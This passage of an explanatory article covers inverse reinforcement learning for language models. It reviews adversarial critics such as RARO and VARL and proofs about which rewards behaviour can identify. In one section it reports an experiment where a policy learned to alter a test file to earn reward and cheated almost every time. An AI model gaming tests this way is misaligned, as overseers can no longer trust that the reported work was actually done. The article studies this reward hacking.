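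The reward also measures departure from the reference model, so an answer's popularity among experts only partly determines its reward. If the reference model gave an answer 90% of the time and experts gave it 80% of the time, its reward would be negative even though it is the experts' favourite. Because of the constant, rewards can only be compared between answers to the same question. Adding 5 to all three rewards in the table would leave the best policy unchanged, which is the simplest case of different rewards fitting the same behaviour equally well.

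With real outputs nobody can fill in such a table, because experts never write the same essay twice. Developers instead train a model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, that can score essays it has never seen. They choose $\phi$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under the best policy for that reward, which means following the gradient

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

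Each update raises the reward of the experts' outputs and lowers that of the policy's outputs. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the update reduces to the feature-matching rule. Finding $\pi^*$ after every change to the reward would take far too long, so developers alternate between small updates to the reward and to the policy.

### A critic's verdict as the reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the features with a critic. The critic $D$ reads an output and estimates the probability that it came from an expert. Its training objective is

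$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(1-D(x,y))]$$

which rewards confidence when it is right and punishes it severely when it is wrong. The best possible critic reports

$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

In the example with three answers, if the policy still behaves like the reference model, the critic's output $D$ would be 0.62 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The logarithm of the odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, is then 0.47 for A and −0.69 for B, the same rewards as before. A critic can therefore estimate the ratio of the experts' probability to the policy's from samples, even when neither probability is known.

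Using the log-odds as the reward also solves the problem with supervised fine-tuning. The average log-odds over the policy's outputs is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$, so maximising it minimises the swapped divergence, which penalises awkward mixtures. Other formulas for turning the verdict into a reward correspond to other measures of distance between the policy and the experts. Ho and Ermon's formula, for example, corresponds to a measure that treats the two symmetrically.

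A critic's reward keeps changing during training because it depends on the current policy. If the policy ever matched the experts exactly, the best critic would assign 0.5 to every output, so all outputs would get the same reward. The policy could then learn nothing more from the critic, and a developer who saved that critic couldn't use it to distinguish good work from bad in other systems.

### RARO

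*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic to teach language models to reason. An archive usually contains the expert's answer but not the reasoning behind it. To fine-tune a reasoning model on the answer alone, a developer would have to sum the answer's probability over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible. A critic evaluates only final answers, so the model can reason in whatever way produces good ones.

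Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic, with different instructions for the two roles. It repeats the following steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes several answers to it.
2. As critic, it sees each answer beside the expert's answer to the same question. It reasons about the pair and then names the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
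3. The critic gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert, 0 for choosing wrongly and usually 0.55 for a tie. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The pairs go into a replay buffer, a store of everything the policy has written so far. Half of the critic's practice comes from this store and half from new answers.
5. A single reinforcement learning update adjusts the shared model for both roles.

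Comparing answers in pairs gives the critic a reference point, which becomes more useful as the policy improves. The tie option means the critic doesn't have to guess. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, it does better by declaring one whenever it is less than 55% confident, and the policy then gets a fixed reward of 0.6 instead of one that depends on a guess. The replay buffer keeps the policy from reusing patterns that once fooled the critic. When Cai and colleagues removed it, the policy returned to such patterns, which the critic could no longer detect, and training eventually collapsed.

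The full method reached 41.3% accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of varied maths problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7%. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without ties, 36.9% without pairs and 35.4% without the replay buffer. When the critic had to answer without reasoning first, it declared a tie every time and accuracy was 35.9%.

The main results cover two verifiable tasks and one open-ended task. In Countdown, one of the verifiable tasks, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For the open-ended task, poetry, Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each, and used the original poem as the expert's answer.

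| Training method | Countdown accuracy (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath accuracy (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a checker | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

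The critic was also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% with one answer to 68.4%.

The maths results are impressive, but they overstate how well the method learns without an objective measure. In DeepMath, the expert's answer is only the final result, such as a number or an equation. If the policy reaches the same result, the critic should declare a tie, which gives the policy a reward of 0.6. The expert's answer therefore works partly as an answer key. In Countdown, the critic can find a wrong answer by doing the arithmetic. In both tasks, the most useful difference between the expert and the policy is that the expert is right, so the policy has to learn to give correct answers to match the expert.

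The evidence is weaker for poems, which offer no such guarantee. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged which poem was better, and no human rated the results. A preference rate of 25% is a large gain over fine-tuning, but a model that wrote as well as the experts would score 50%. Training was also less stable, with the rewards of both policy and critic oscillating. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that its written explanations are hard to condense into a stable rubric.

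### VARL

Some tasks have a test that covers only part of what matters. Unit tests can establish that a program works, but not that a colleague could follow the change. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a test with a critic. Their method, VARL, gives an output the reward

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\cdot D(x,y)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output passes the test and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the critic's probability that the output is a demonstration. A working repair that the critic thinks has a 60% chance of being human gets 0.6. A broken one gets nothing, however human it looks.

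The first experiment used 22,000 buggy Python programs with human repairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the unit tests made the model more accurate, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved, and the model trained with it changed about as much of each program as human programmers did.

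Damani and colleagues had no real test for stories, so they used a language model's preference between the policy's story and a human one. VARL raised the share of stories that a different, stronger model preferred to the human ones from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's preference alone scored slightly higher but made the stories much more alike. More than half of these had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and around 30% were overwritten, which was rare under every other method. Language models also labelled the tones and styles. VARL demonstrably added variety similar to that of human stories, but whether people would enjoy its stories more is still an open question.

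One experiment used a flawed test. The policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a separate test file unchanged, but it could also get the reward by altering the test. Another AI model, o4-mini, had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated in this way. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy soon cheated almost every time. With VARL, true accuracy rose from about 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated about 1% of the time by the end.

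The formula for the best critic shows how a critic can discourage behaviour that some demonstrations contain. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, compared with a tenth of the demonstrations, the critic gives a cheating output a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or about 0.17, and an honest one $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, or about 0.64, which is almost four times as high. Damani and colleagues saw this effect when cheating rose briefly around the thirtieth step and then fell. But the same formula favours cheating once the policy cheats less often than the demonstrations, so perfect imitation would have settled at 10%. If most demonstrations cheated, the critic would train the policy to cheat. The final cheating rate of 1% was lower than the theory predicts, and a developer shouldn't count on the same result elsewhere.

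If VARL added the two scores instead of multiplying them, altering a test would still earn a full point even after the critic had identified the cheating. In the experiments, adding worked about as well as multiplying for bug fixing, where the scores rarely conflict, but much worse on the flawed test.

An alternative that would take less compute is to fine-tune on the demonstrations and then penalise the policy for drifting from the fine-tuned model. On the flawed test, this left the cheating rate above 96% at every penalty strength Damani and colleagues tried. Unlike a critic, which scores the answer as a whole, the penalty adds up differences token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

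### Style and substance

A critic rewards the policy for being indistinguishable from the expert. The policy can earn this reward by becoming as good as the expert, but the expert's visible style is usually quicker to learn. Suppose the foundation's reviewers all write "I wonder whether" before a criticism and the assistant never does. A critic can detect this difference after a few hundred comments, long before it can distinguish sound criticisms from unsound ones. Once the assistant starts using the phrase, its reward rises without any improvement in its advice.

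VARL's bug-fixing experiment tests this directly. Damani and colleagues trained one version on the critic's verdict alone, without unit tests. It learned to make small edits like a human programmer, but its repairs were no more likely to work. The human repairs worked and many of the policy's did not, so the data contained the difference between correct and incorrect repairs, but the critic evidently didn't learn to recognise it. Checking that an edit is correct is harder than seeing its size, because it requires understanding the program.

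In the story experiment, a critic given full stories relied heavily on an even cruder feature, their length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as the two models adapted to each other. Damani and colleagues then had a language model summarise each story's plot, tone and style, and gave the critic only the summaries. Training became steadier and the stories scored higher. This works because someone decided which properties of a story matter, much as in feature matching.

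Sun and van der Schaar describe the same problem in chatbots. Demonstrations written by humans or a stronger model differ from the policy's outputs in many small ways, such as favourite verbs and formatting, so a critic can succeed by detecting the source of the text. To avoid this, they don't train the critic on the demonstrations. Instead, they fine-tune the model on the demonstrations and then train the critic to distinguish the fine-tuned model's outputs from the original model's. Because the two models are nearly the same, their outputs differ mostly in ways that fine-tuning introduced.

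To test this critic, they generated many replies with the fine-tuned model and kept the one the critic scored highest. GPT-4 preferred the selected replies to the model's ordinary ones 93% of the time on helpfulness and 68% on harmlessness. The critic did about as well as a reward model trained on human comparisons, winning more often on harmlessness and less often on helpfulness. But GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, so it may have favored some replies because they sounded like its own. The method also can't separate the improvements fine-tuning made from its side effects, so if fine-tuning made replies both more accurate and longer, the critic rewards both.

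*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) measured how closely a critic's rewards track substance rather than format. The critic, called R-AIRL, scores a solution as it unfolds, so it can reward good reasoning as well as good answers. For a test on school maths, the researchers first trained it with the experts' solutions as good examples and the policy's as bad ones. Its rewards had a correlation of only 0.18 with whether the answer was correct, and 0.28 with whether the solution followed the expected format. The policy trained on these rewards solved 31% of the problems.

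They then also counted a policy's solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's, and as bad only if it didn't. The critic could no longer reliably tell good examples from bad by who wrote them. The correlation with correctness rose to 0.47 and the policy's accuracy to 56%. Next they introduced errors into expert solutions, such as a wrong number or a flipped sign, and used these as additional bad examples. The correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and the correlation with format fell to 0.11. Accuracy hardly changed, but the critic became better at picking the best of several solutions.

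With these changes, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of its three versions in each. The versions differ in how often the critic gives a score. On school maths, one model reached 85.8% with a single score at the end of each solution, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. With a score for every token, the same model fell to 38.4%, because every small error in the critic's scores went into training.

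Frequent scores are more useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, inserted one error into each, and checked where the critic's score dropped most sharply. For the best model, the drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. A critic that could do this for research proposals could point to the paragraph where an argument goes wrong.

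Building one would be difficult, because the step that made R-AIRL work requires answers that can match. In school maths the expert's final answer is the correct answer, so comparing against it is a form of verification, even though nobody supplies a separate checker and Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of external verifiers. Two good comments on the same proposal may have no sentence in common. The first version of the experiment, with its correlation of 0.18, is more relevant to tasks like that.

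The method of planting errors transfers more easily to the foundation's problem. The foundation could spoil good comments, for instance by attaching a sensible criticism to a draft it doesn't apply to. The same polite phrases would then appear in good and bad examples, so the critic would have to learn whether a comment fits its draft. However, it would learn to catch only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

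### Going beyond the demonstrators

Developers often hope that a policy trained on a learned reward will outperform the people who provided the demonstrations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Show, Don't Tell* that their method, DITTO, can do this. DITTO adapts a language model to one person using fewer than ten samples of that person's writing. It assumes that the person would prefer each sample to anything the model writes for the same prompt, and that later versions of the model are better than earlier ones. These assumptions let the developer generate as many comparisons as they like from a few samples.

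Training uses the link between behaviour and reward. Instead of building a separate reward model, DITTO takes $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred output $y^w$ and a rejected one $y^l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

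where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The unknown constant for each question appears in both rewards and cancels. Every so often the model writes new outputs, which join the comparisons as rejected examples.

Sixteen people each wrote four emails as samples and then compared emails from several systems. They chose DITTO's in 72.1% of its comparisons, against 60.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 48.1% for GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt. In a separate trial with one person's emails, DITTO with four samples did better than training on 500 of that person's comparisons between outputs of the original model. These results are good evidence that demonstrations carry a lot of information about how someone wants to sound. But nobody compared DITTO's emails with ones the participants had written themselves, so the study doesn't test whether DITTO's were better.

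The argument that it can is a lemma. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that DITTO learns and $r$ the person's true reward. According to Shaikh and colleagues, $\hat\pi$ gets a higher average reward than the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r] \;>\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This condition requires the best policy to be good enough compared with the demonstrations, and the learned policy to be close enough to the best one. The lemma is correct but circular, because its condition is equivalent to its conclusion. From the earlier derivation, $J(\pi^*) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ equals $J(\hat\pi)$, which is the learned policy's average reward minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rearranging the condition then gives $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]$,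 which is the conclusion that DITTO surpasses the demonstrator. Elsewhere the paper also assumes that the demonstrator already gets the highest possible average reward, in which case no policy could do better.

There are sounder reasons to think a policy could improve on its demonstrators. People make mistakes they would recognise, and a reward can separate their usual choices from their occasional ones. In the example with three answers, experts chose A 80% of the time and B 20%. If a developer leaves out C and uses the rewards learned at $\beta = 1$ to train a new policy with $\beta = 0.5$, the policy chooses A 93% of the time. If B was a slip, the new policy is more reliable than any of the experts.

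Comparisons between better and worse work also give a policy a direction to follow beyond the best examples. In research on simulated control tasks, a reward learned from ranked demonstrations could train a policy to outperform the best of them. DITTO borrows this idea by ranking versions of a model, and Sun and van der Schaar borrow it by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. How far a policy can usefully go in the direction a ranking gives depends on whether the ranking reflects quality or only resemblance to the expert.

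The most dependable way to surpass the demonstrators is to add a test. A VARL policy can become better than human programmers at fixing bugs while still editing as they do, because the critic rewards human-like edits and unit tests can confirm repairs that no demonstrator would have found.

A critic used alone discourages a policy from surpassing the experts, because it gives low scores to good work that the experts didn't write. If RARO's policy began to write better poems than the poets, it would lose reward for its best lines. This is hypothetical so far, since the judges preferred the human work in most comparisons for both RARO's poems and VARL's stories. Of the policies covered here, only the fine-tuned GPT-2 seemed to beat its demonstrator, outscoring GPT-4 on harmless replies. GPT-4's score may have been lower because its service declined to answer some of the test prompts.

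Sharpening the experts' habits can also remove choices they made on purpose. Suppose reviewers gave answer A, which criticises a proposal's method, 80% of the time, and answer B, which only praises its question, 20% of the time. If they chose B when they were tired, an assistant that chooses it less often is an improvement. If they chose it for first-time applicants who needed encouragement, the assistant has lost something deliberate. The split in the archive would be the same in both cases.

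## What examples cannot reveal about the demonstrator's goal

More comments from the foundation's reviewers wouldn't show whether they left out criticism because they were tired or because they wanted to encourage beginners. Inverse reinforcement learning has to settle questions like this to infer a reward, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly which ones they can settle by observing behaviour.

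Suppose the developer knows the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, and the demonstrator never makes a mistake. There are then no more examples to collect, so anything the developer still can't infer about the goal must be something that behaviour alone can't reveal.

### Many rewards fit one faultless demonstrator

The simplest reward that fits any behaviour is zero for everything. If no action earns anything, all actions are equally good, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) point out that no observation can exclude this reward, because a person without preferences could act exactly like a person who has them. Amin and Singh therefore require a learning method to find the right reward only when the demonstrator has some preference.

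Like adding a constant, multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to a choice of units. Someone who values four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same decisions as someone who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This rarely causes trouble, but a developer who combines a learned reward with another term, such as a length penalty, has to choose their relative scale without help from the demonstrations.

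Potential shaping is harder to dismiss as a matter of units. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$, and for a step from $s$ to $s'$ change the reward to

$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later.

Suppose a reviewer reads a draft, checks its analysis and sends a comment. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short. Under the reward $R$, a comment is worth 8 if the reviewer has checked the analysis and 4 if not, and nothing else counts. The function $\Phi$ equals 4 once the reviewer has read the draft, 8 once the reviewer has checked the analysis, and 0 in every other situation.

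| Step | $R$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the draft | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
| Check the analysis | 0 | 0.5 × 8 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| Send the comment | 8 | 0.5 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 |

The careful review has a total of 2 under both rewards, since the 8 points under $R$ come two steps late and count for a quarter. If the reviewer skips the check, the total is 1 under both rewards. Under $R'$, the reviewer gets 2 for reading, −4 for skipping and 4 for sending, which after discounting is 2 − 2 + 1. The careful review therefore scores 1 point more under either reward, even though a reviewer with reward $R$ wants to send a sound comment and one with $R'$ likes opening drafts and dislikes skipping checks.

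The totals agree because each step adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the next step subtracts the same amount. If $\Phi$ is zero when the task ends, only the starting state's $\Phi$ remains, which is the same for every course of action. For a language model each token is a step, so two graders could credit different sentences of a comment and still train the same policy. A learned score for every token therefore doesn't necessarily show which sentence the expert cared about.

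### What each demonstrator model leaves open

To infer a reward, a developer needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumption about how a person's goals produce behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out what remains ambiguous about the reward under the three most common demonstrator models.

The optimality model says that the person always takes a best action. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

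$$P(a \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best total reward still available after action $a$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable person. The maximal causal entropy model says that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which extends the earlier formula linking reward and policy to tasks with many steps. Skalse and Abate defend it as a picture of someone who avoids plans that a single slip would ruin. Such a traveller may take a direct train even though a route with two changes is slightly faster.

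The two models that allow mistakes leave little ambiguity about the reward. Two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. For example, if a recommended proposal has an even chance of being funded, a reviewer acts the same whether funding is worth 10 and rejection 0, or both are worth 5. Neither change affects how policies rank, so a reward that fits the behaviour ranks every policy correctly, provided the person follows the model and the setting stays the same.

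The optimality model leaves much more of the goal undetermined, because a demonstrator who always picks the best action doesn't show how the others rank. If reviewers ask for a control group every time one is missing, their comments don't show whether they would consider failing to ask a minor flaw or a serious mistake, which an assistant that sometimes falls short would need to know.

A developer can infer from a demonstrator's mistakes how much more the demonstrator values one action than another. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$, for example, a person who chooses one action 20 times as often as another values it about 3 points more. A fallible demonstrator can therefore teach more than a perfect one, if the developer knows what kind of mistakes to expect.

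None of this ensures that a learned reward will work in a new setting. Suppose the reviewers' software never let them close a draft and open it again. Their demonstrations couldn't show what they thought of doing so, and the learned version of $R'$ might give it a value of 0. An assistant with different software could then keep opening and closing a draft forever without writing a comment. It would earn a total of 2 + 0.5 + 0.125 and so on, or about 2.67 points, which is more than the 2 points for a careful review.

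A change in how much the assistant discounts future rewards can also cause problems. Without discounting, a careful review scores 8 under $R$ and a careless one scores 4, but both score 2 under $R'$, so $R'$ gives the assistant no reason to check the analysis.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A small distance means that a policy trained on one reward does nearly as well as possible on the other, and a distance of 1 means that the two rank policies in opposite orders. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old setting can be a distance of 1 apart in the new one if the settings differ in their discount factor, or in the probabilities of what follows an action in even a single situation. The only exception is a change of discount factor where actions don't affect what happens next.

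In the funding example, adding a million points to success and subtracting a million from rejection doesn't change the reviewer's behaviour at even odds, because the two cancel. But if the chance of success rises only slightly, to 51%, recommending the proposal becomes worth an extra 20,000 points. The demonstrations don't exclude this reward. No sensible learning method would produce it, but only because of the method's bias towards modest numbers.

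How far this applies to language models depends on the task. When an assistant writes a single comment, each token is added to the text before it, as it would be for a reviewer. But when an assistant advises authors over several weeks, they may not respond to it as they would to a famous scientist.

### Choosing what the demonstrator faces

A developer who can choose which situations the demonstrator faces can remove part of the ambiguity. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also like a square $y$ that lies on the way. A second maze with separate routes to $x$ and $y$ can distinguish these possibilities. If the agent goes to $y$ when $y$ is 4 steps away and $x$ is 11, the developer also learns roughly how the agent values the two squares relative to each other.

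Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with complete control over where actions lead can recover the whole reward, apart from its units. They assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes and that rewards depend only on the situation. The experimenter first finds the best and worst situations through a knockout tournament in which the demonstrator chooses between pairs. For each remaining situation $s$, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst situation with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. If the worst is worth 0 and the best 1, a demonstrator who is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$ values $s$ at 0.7.

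Each answer halves the range in which the right $\alpha$ can lie, and one experiment can test all situations at once. So the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ situations and a precision of $\varepsilon$. About 30 experiments would be enough for 1,000 situations and a precision of one in a thousand.

Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, Amin and Singh could only add walls to make mazes. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the reward was typically wrong by more than 5 points on some square. They give a method for choosing each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as it can, and prove that the method needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

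The foundation could commission new reviews of paired drafts that differ only in whether the study tests for a statistical effect, then see whether reviewers ask about sample size for both versions. A few dozen such pairs might distinguish between explanations that fit thousands of archived comments equally well.

A developer who only wants to imitate the reviewers may not need to know their true reward. Skalse and Abate agree that for imitation, it isn't fundamentally important that the inferred reward match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps with the copying. An assistant that sees the same sort of drafts and aims only to match the reviewers could train on a reward for opening drafts and still behave well. However, people often want a reward for other reasons, and the true reward matters for all three that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) list in *Occam's razor is insufficient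 to infer the preferences of irrational agents*: the system has to outperform humans, work in new environments or be interpretable.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and many of these are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann model a person with two unknowns. The reward $R$ is what the person wants, and the planner $p$ is everything that turns wants into actions, including knowledge, habits and biases. Together they produce the policy $\pi = p(R)$, which is all an observer sees.

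If the planner can be anything, so can the reward. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores what the person wants and produces $\pi$ regardless. The opposite reward fits too. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A rational reviewer who wants proposals to improve acts exactly like an anti-rational one who wants them to get worse and fails every time. The same comments fit at least five descriptions:

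| Planner | Reward | The reviewer on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, with ordinary human biases | Better proposals | Tries to help and sometimes slips |
| The reverse of that planner | Worse proposals | Tries to do harm and keeps failing |
| Ignores the reward | Zero | Acts from habit and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the reviewer does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly this |
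| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the reviewer does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything but this |

Letting the experimenter choose the environments doesn't help here, because $\pi$ already covers every situation the reviewer could face. Amin and Singh's gambles work only if the demonstrator picks what he prefers. An anti-rational demonstrator, who picks what he likes least, would make the same choices if he had the opposite reward, and the experimenter would mistake his worst situation for his best.

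If every reward remains possible, an assistant could in principle do badly whatever policy it follows. For any policy, there is some reward under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't favour the first row of the table. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Given a program for the simplest planner and reward that fit the reviewer's behaviour, a few extra lines of code apply the planner to the reward, which gives $\pi$, and a few more turn $\pi$ into any of the last three rows. Those rows are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation. Reversing a planner and its reward takes little more than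 two minus signs, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's goal from its opposite either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength, and this seems right. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include that difference and thousands like it.

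Which explanation is simplest also depends on the programming language used to write it. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation takes one character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Simplicity still can't identify the true explanation if running time is included in the measure.

People nevertheless routinely infer one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observation could supply them.

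Examining the demonstrator's internal workings might help reveal its goal. Suppose Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be persuaded by his confidence that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, but either could explain the call. If Alice were a program, one could check whether she had computed the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the program's variables meant what their names suggest.

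With human reviewers, the nearest equivalent is to ask for their reasons. Their answers are useful, but answering is also behaviour, so the developer still has to make the reasonable normative assumption that people report their reasons fairly accurately.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by making the task as easy as possible. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the developer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He considers even this version far from solved. A more accurate model of a person is normally a better one, but a perfectly accurate model only lets a system copy the person, mistakes included. To do better, the system has to distinguish the mistakes from the rest of the behaviour, and making the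 model more accurate does not show which parts are mistakes.

Christiano grants that simple error models work in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Reviewing seems to fall between these. Getting the degrees of freedom wrong is a mistake by any standard, but whether a reviewer was too hard on an ambitious idea depends on what one thinks reviewers should do.

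### Misread actions and information

The theorem allows any planner, however strange, but ordinary errors cause trouble too. Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which slightly misunderstanding a person leads to inferring the wrong reward. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes people know everything relevant infers that the person wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work, perhaps because they believe it works, picked up the wrong bottle, or want its side effects. A person who keeps forgetting passwords appears to enjoy resetting them.

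It isn't always clear whether an action reflects a goal. If somebody attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels actions in videos will record a blow. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what happened in the pilot's mind, which the video doesn't show.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran the inference on a simulated procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last one. A rational person would write it on the first day or never, since waiting only adds a small penalty. After she had relaxed for six days, a model that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it, the model attributed her whole record to a high rate of random error, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. A model that allowed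 for a tendency to overvalue the present never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Long plans make it hard to notice that a model has inferred the wrong goal. If a person does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict every day, but it would score worse if it had a few small errors about how the plan works. The wrong model can be detected only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the model predicts that the person will ignore it.

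Even perfect predictions of a person's behaviour can fail to reveal what that person values. Bob is addicted to cigarettes and would keep smoking in almost any circumstances, so the theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well, including in untested situations. Most people would still not want an AI system to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They judge from what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a formal test of predictions could capture that knowledge.

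The foundation's archive has similar gaps. Suppose a reviewer never comments on the statistics because the foundation has a statistician check them separately. The archive doesn't mention the statistician, so a reward learned from it may give higher scores to reviews that don't discuss statistics.

### How accurate the model of the person has to be

Every model of a demonstrator is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it does under certain conditions, but also proves a result suggesting that it may not always do so.

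When actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a wheel, Hong and colleagues can construct, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. In their illustration, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter $\theta$ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The constructed person follows the assumed model except when $\theta$ is almost 0, when an action within a tiny window around the recorded one becomes about a billion times as likely. If the window is narrow enough, the total probability hardly changes, so the model looks excellent. But because the recorded action lies inside the window, a $\theta$ near 0 is by far the best explanation, and a learner who trusts the model will miss it.

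Such a person would have to be biased at exactly the points that happened to be recorded, and Hong and colleagues think this unlikely in practice. Their good news is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's real and assumed policies. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the squared error in the inferred reward.

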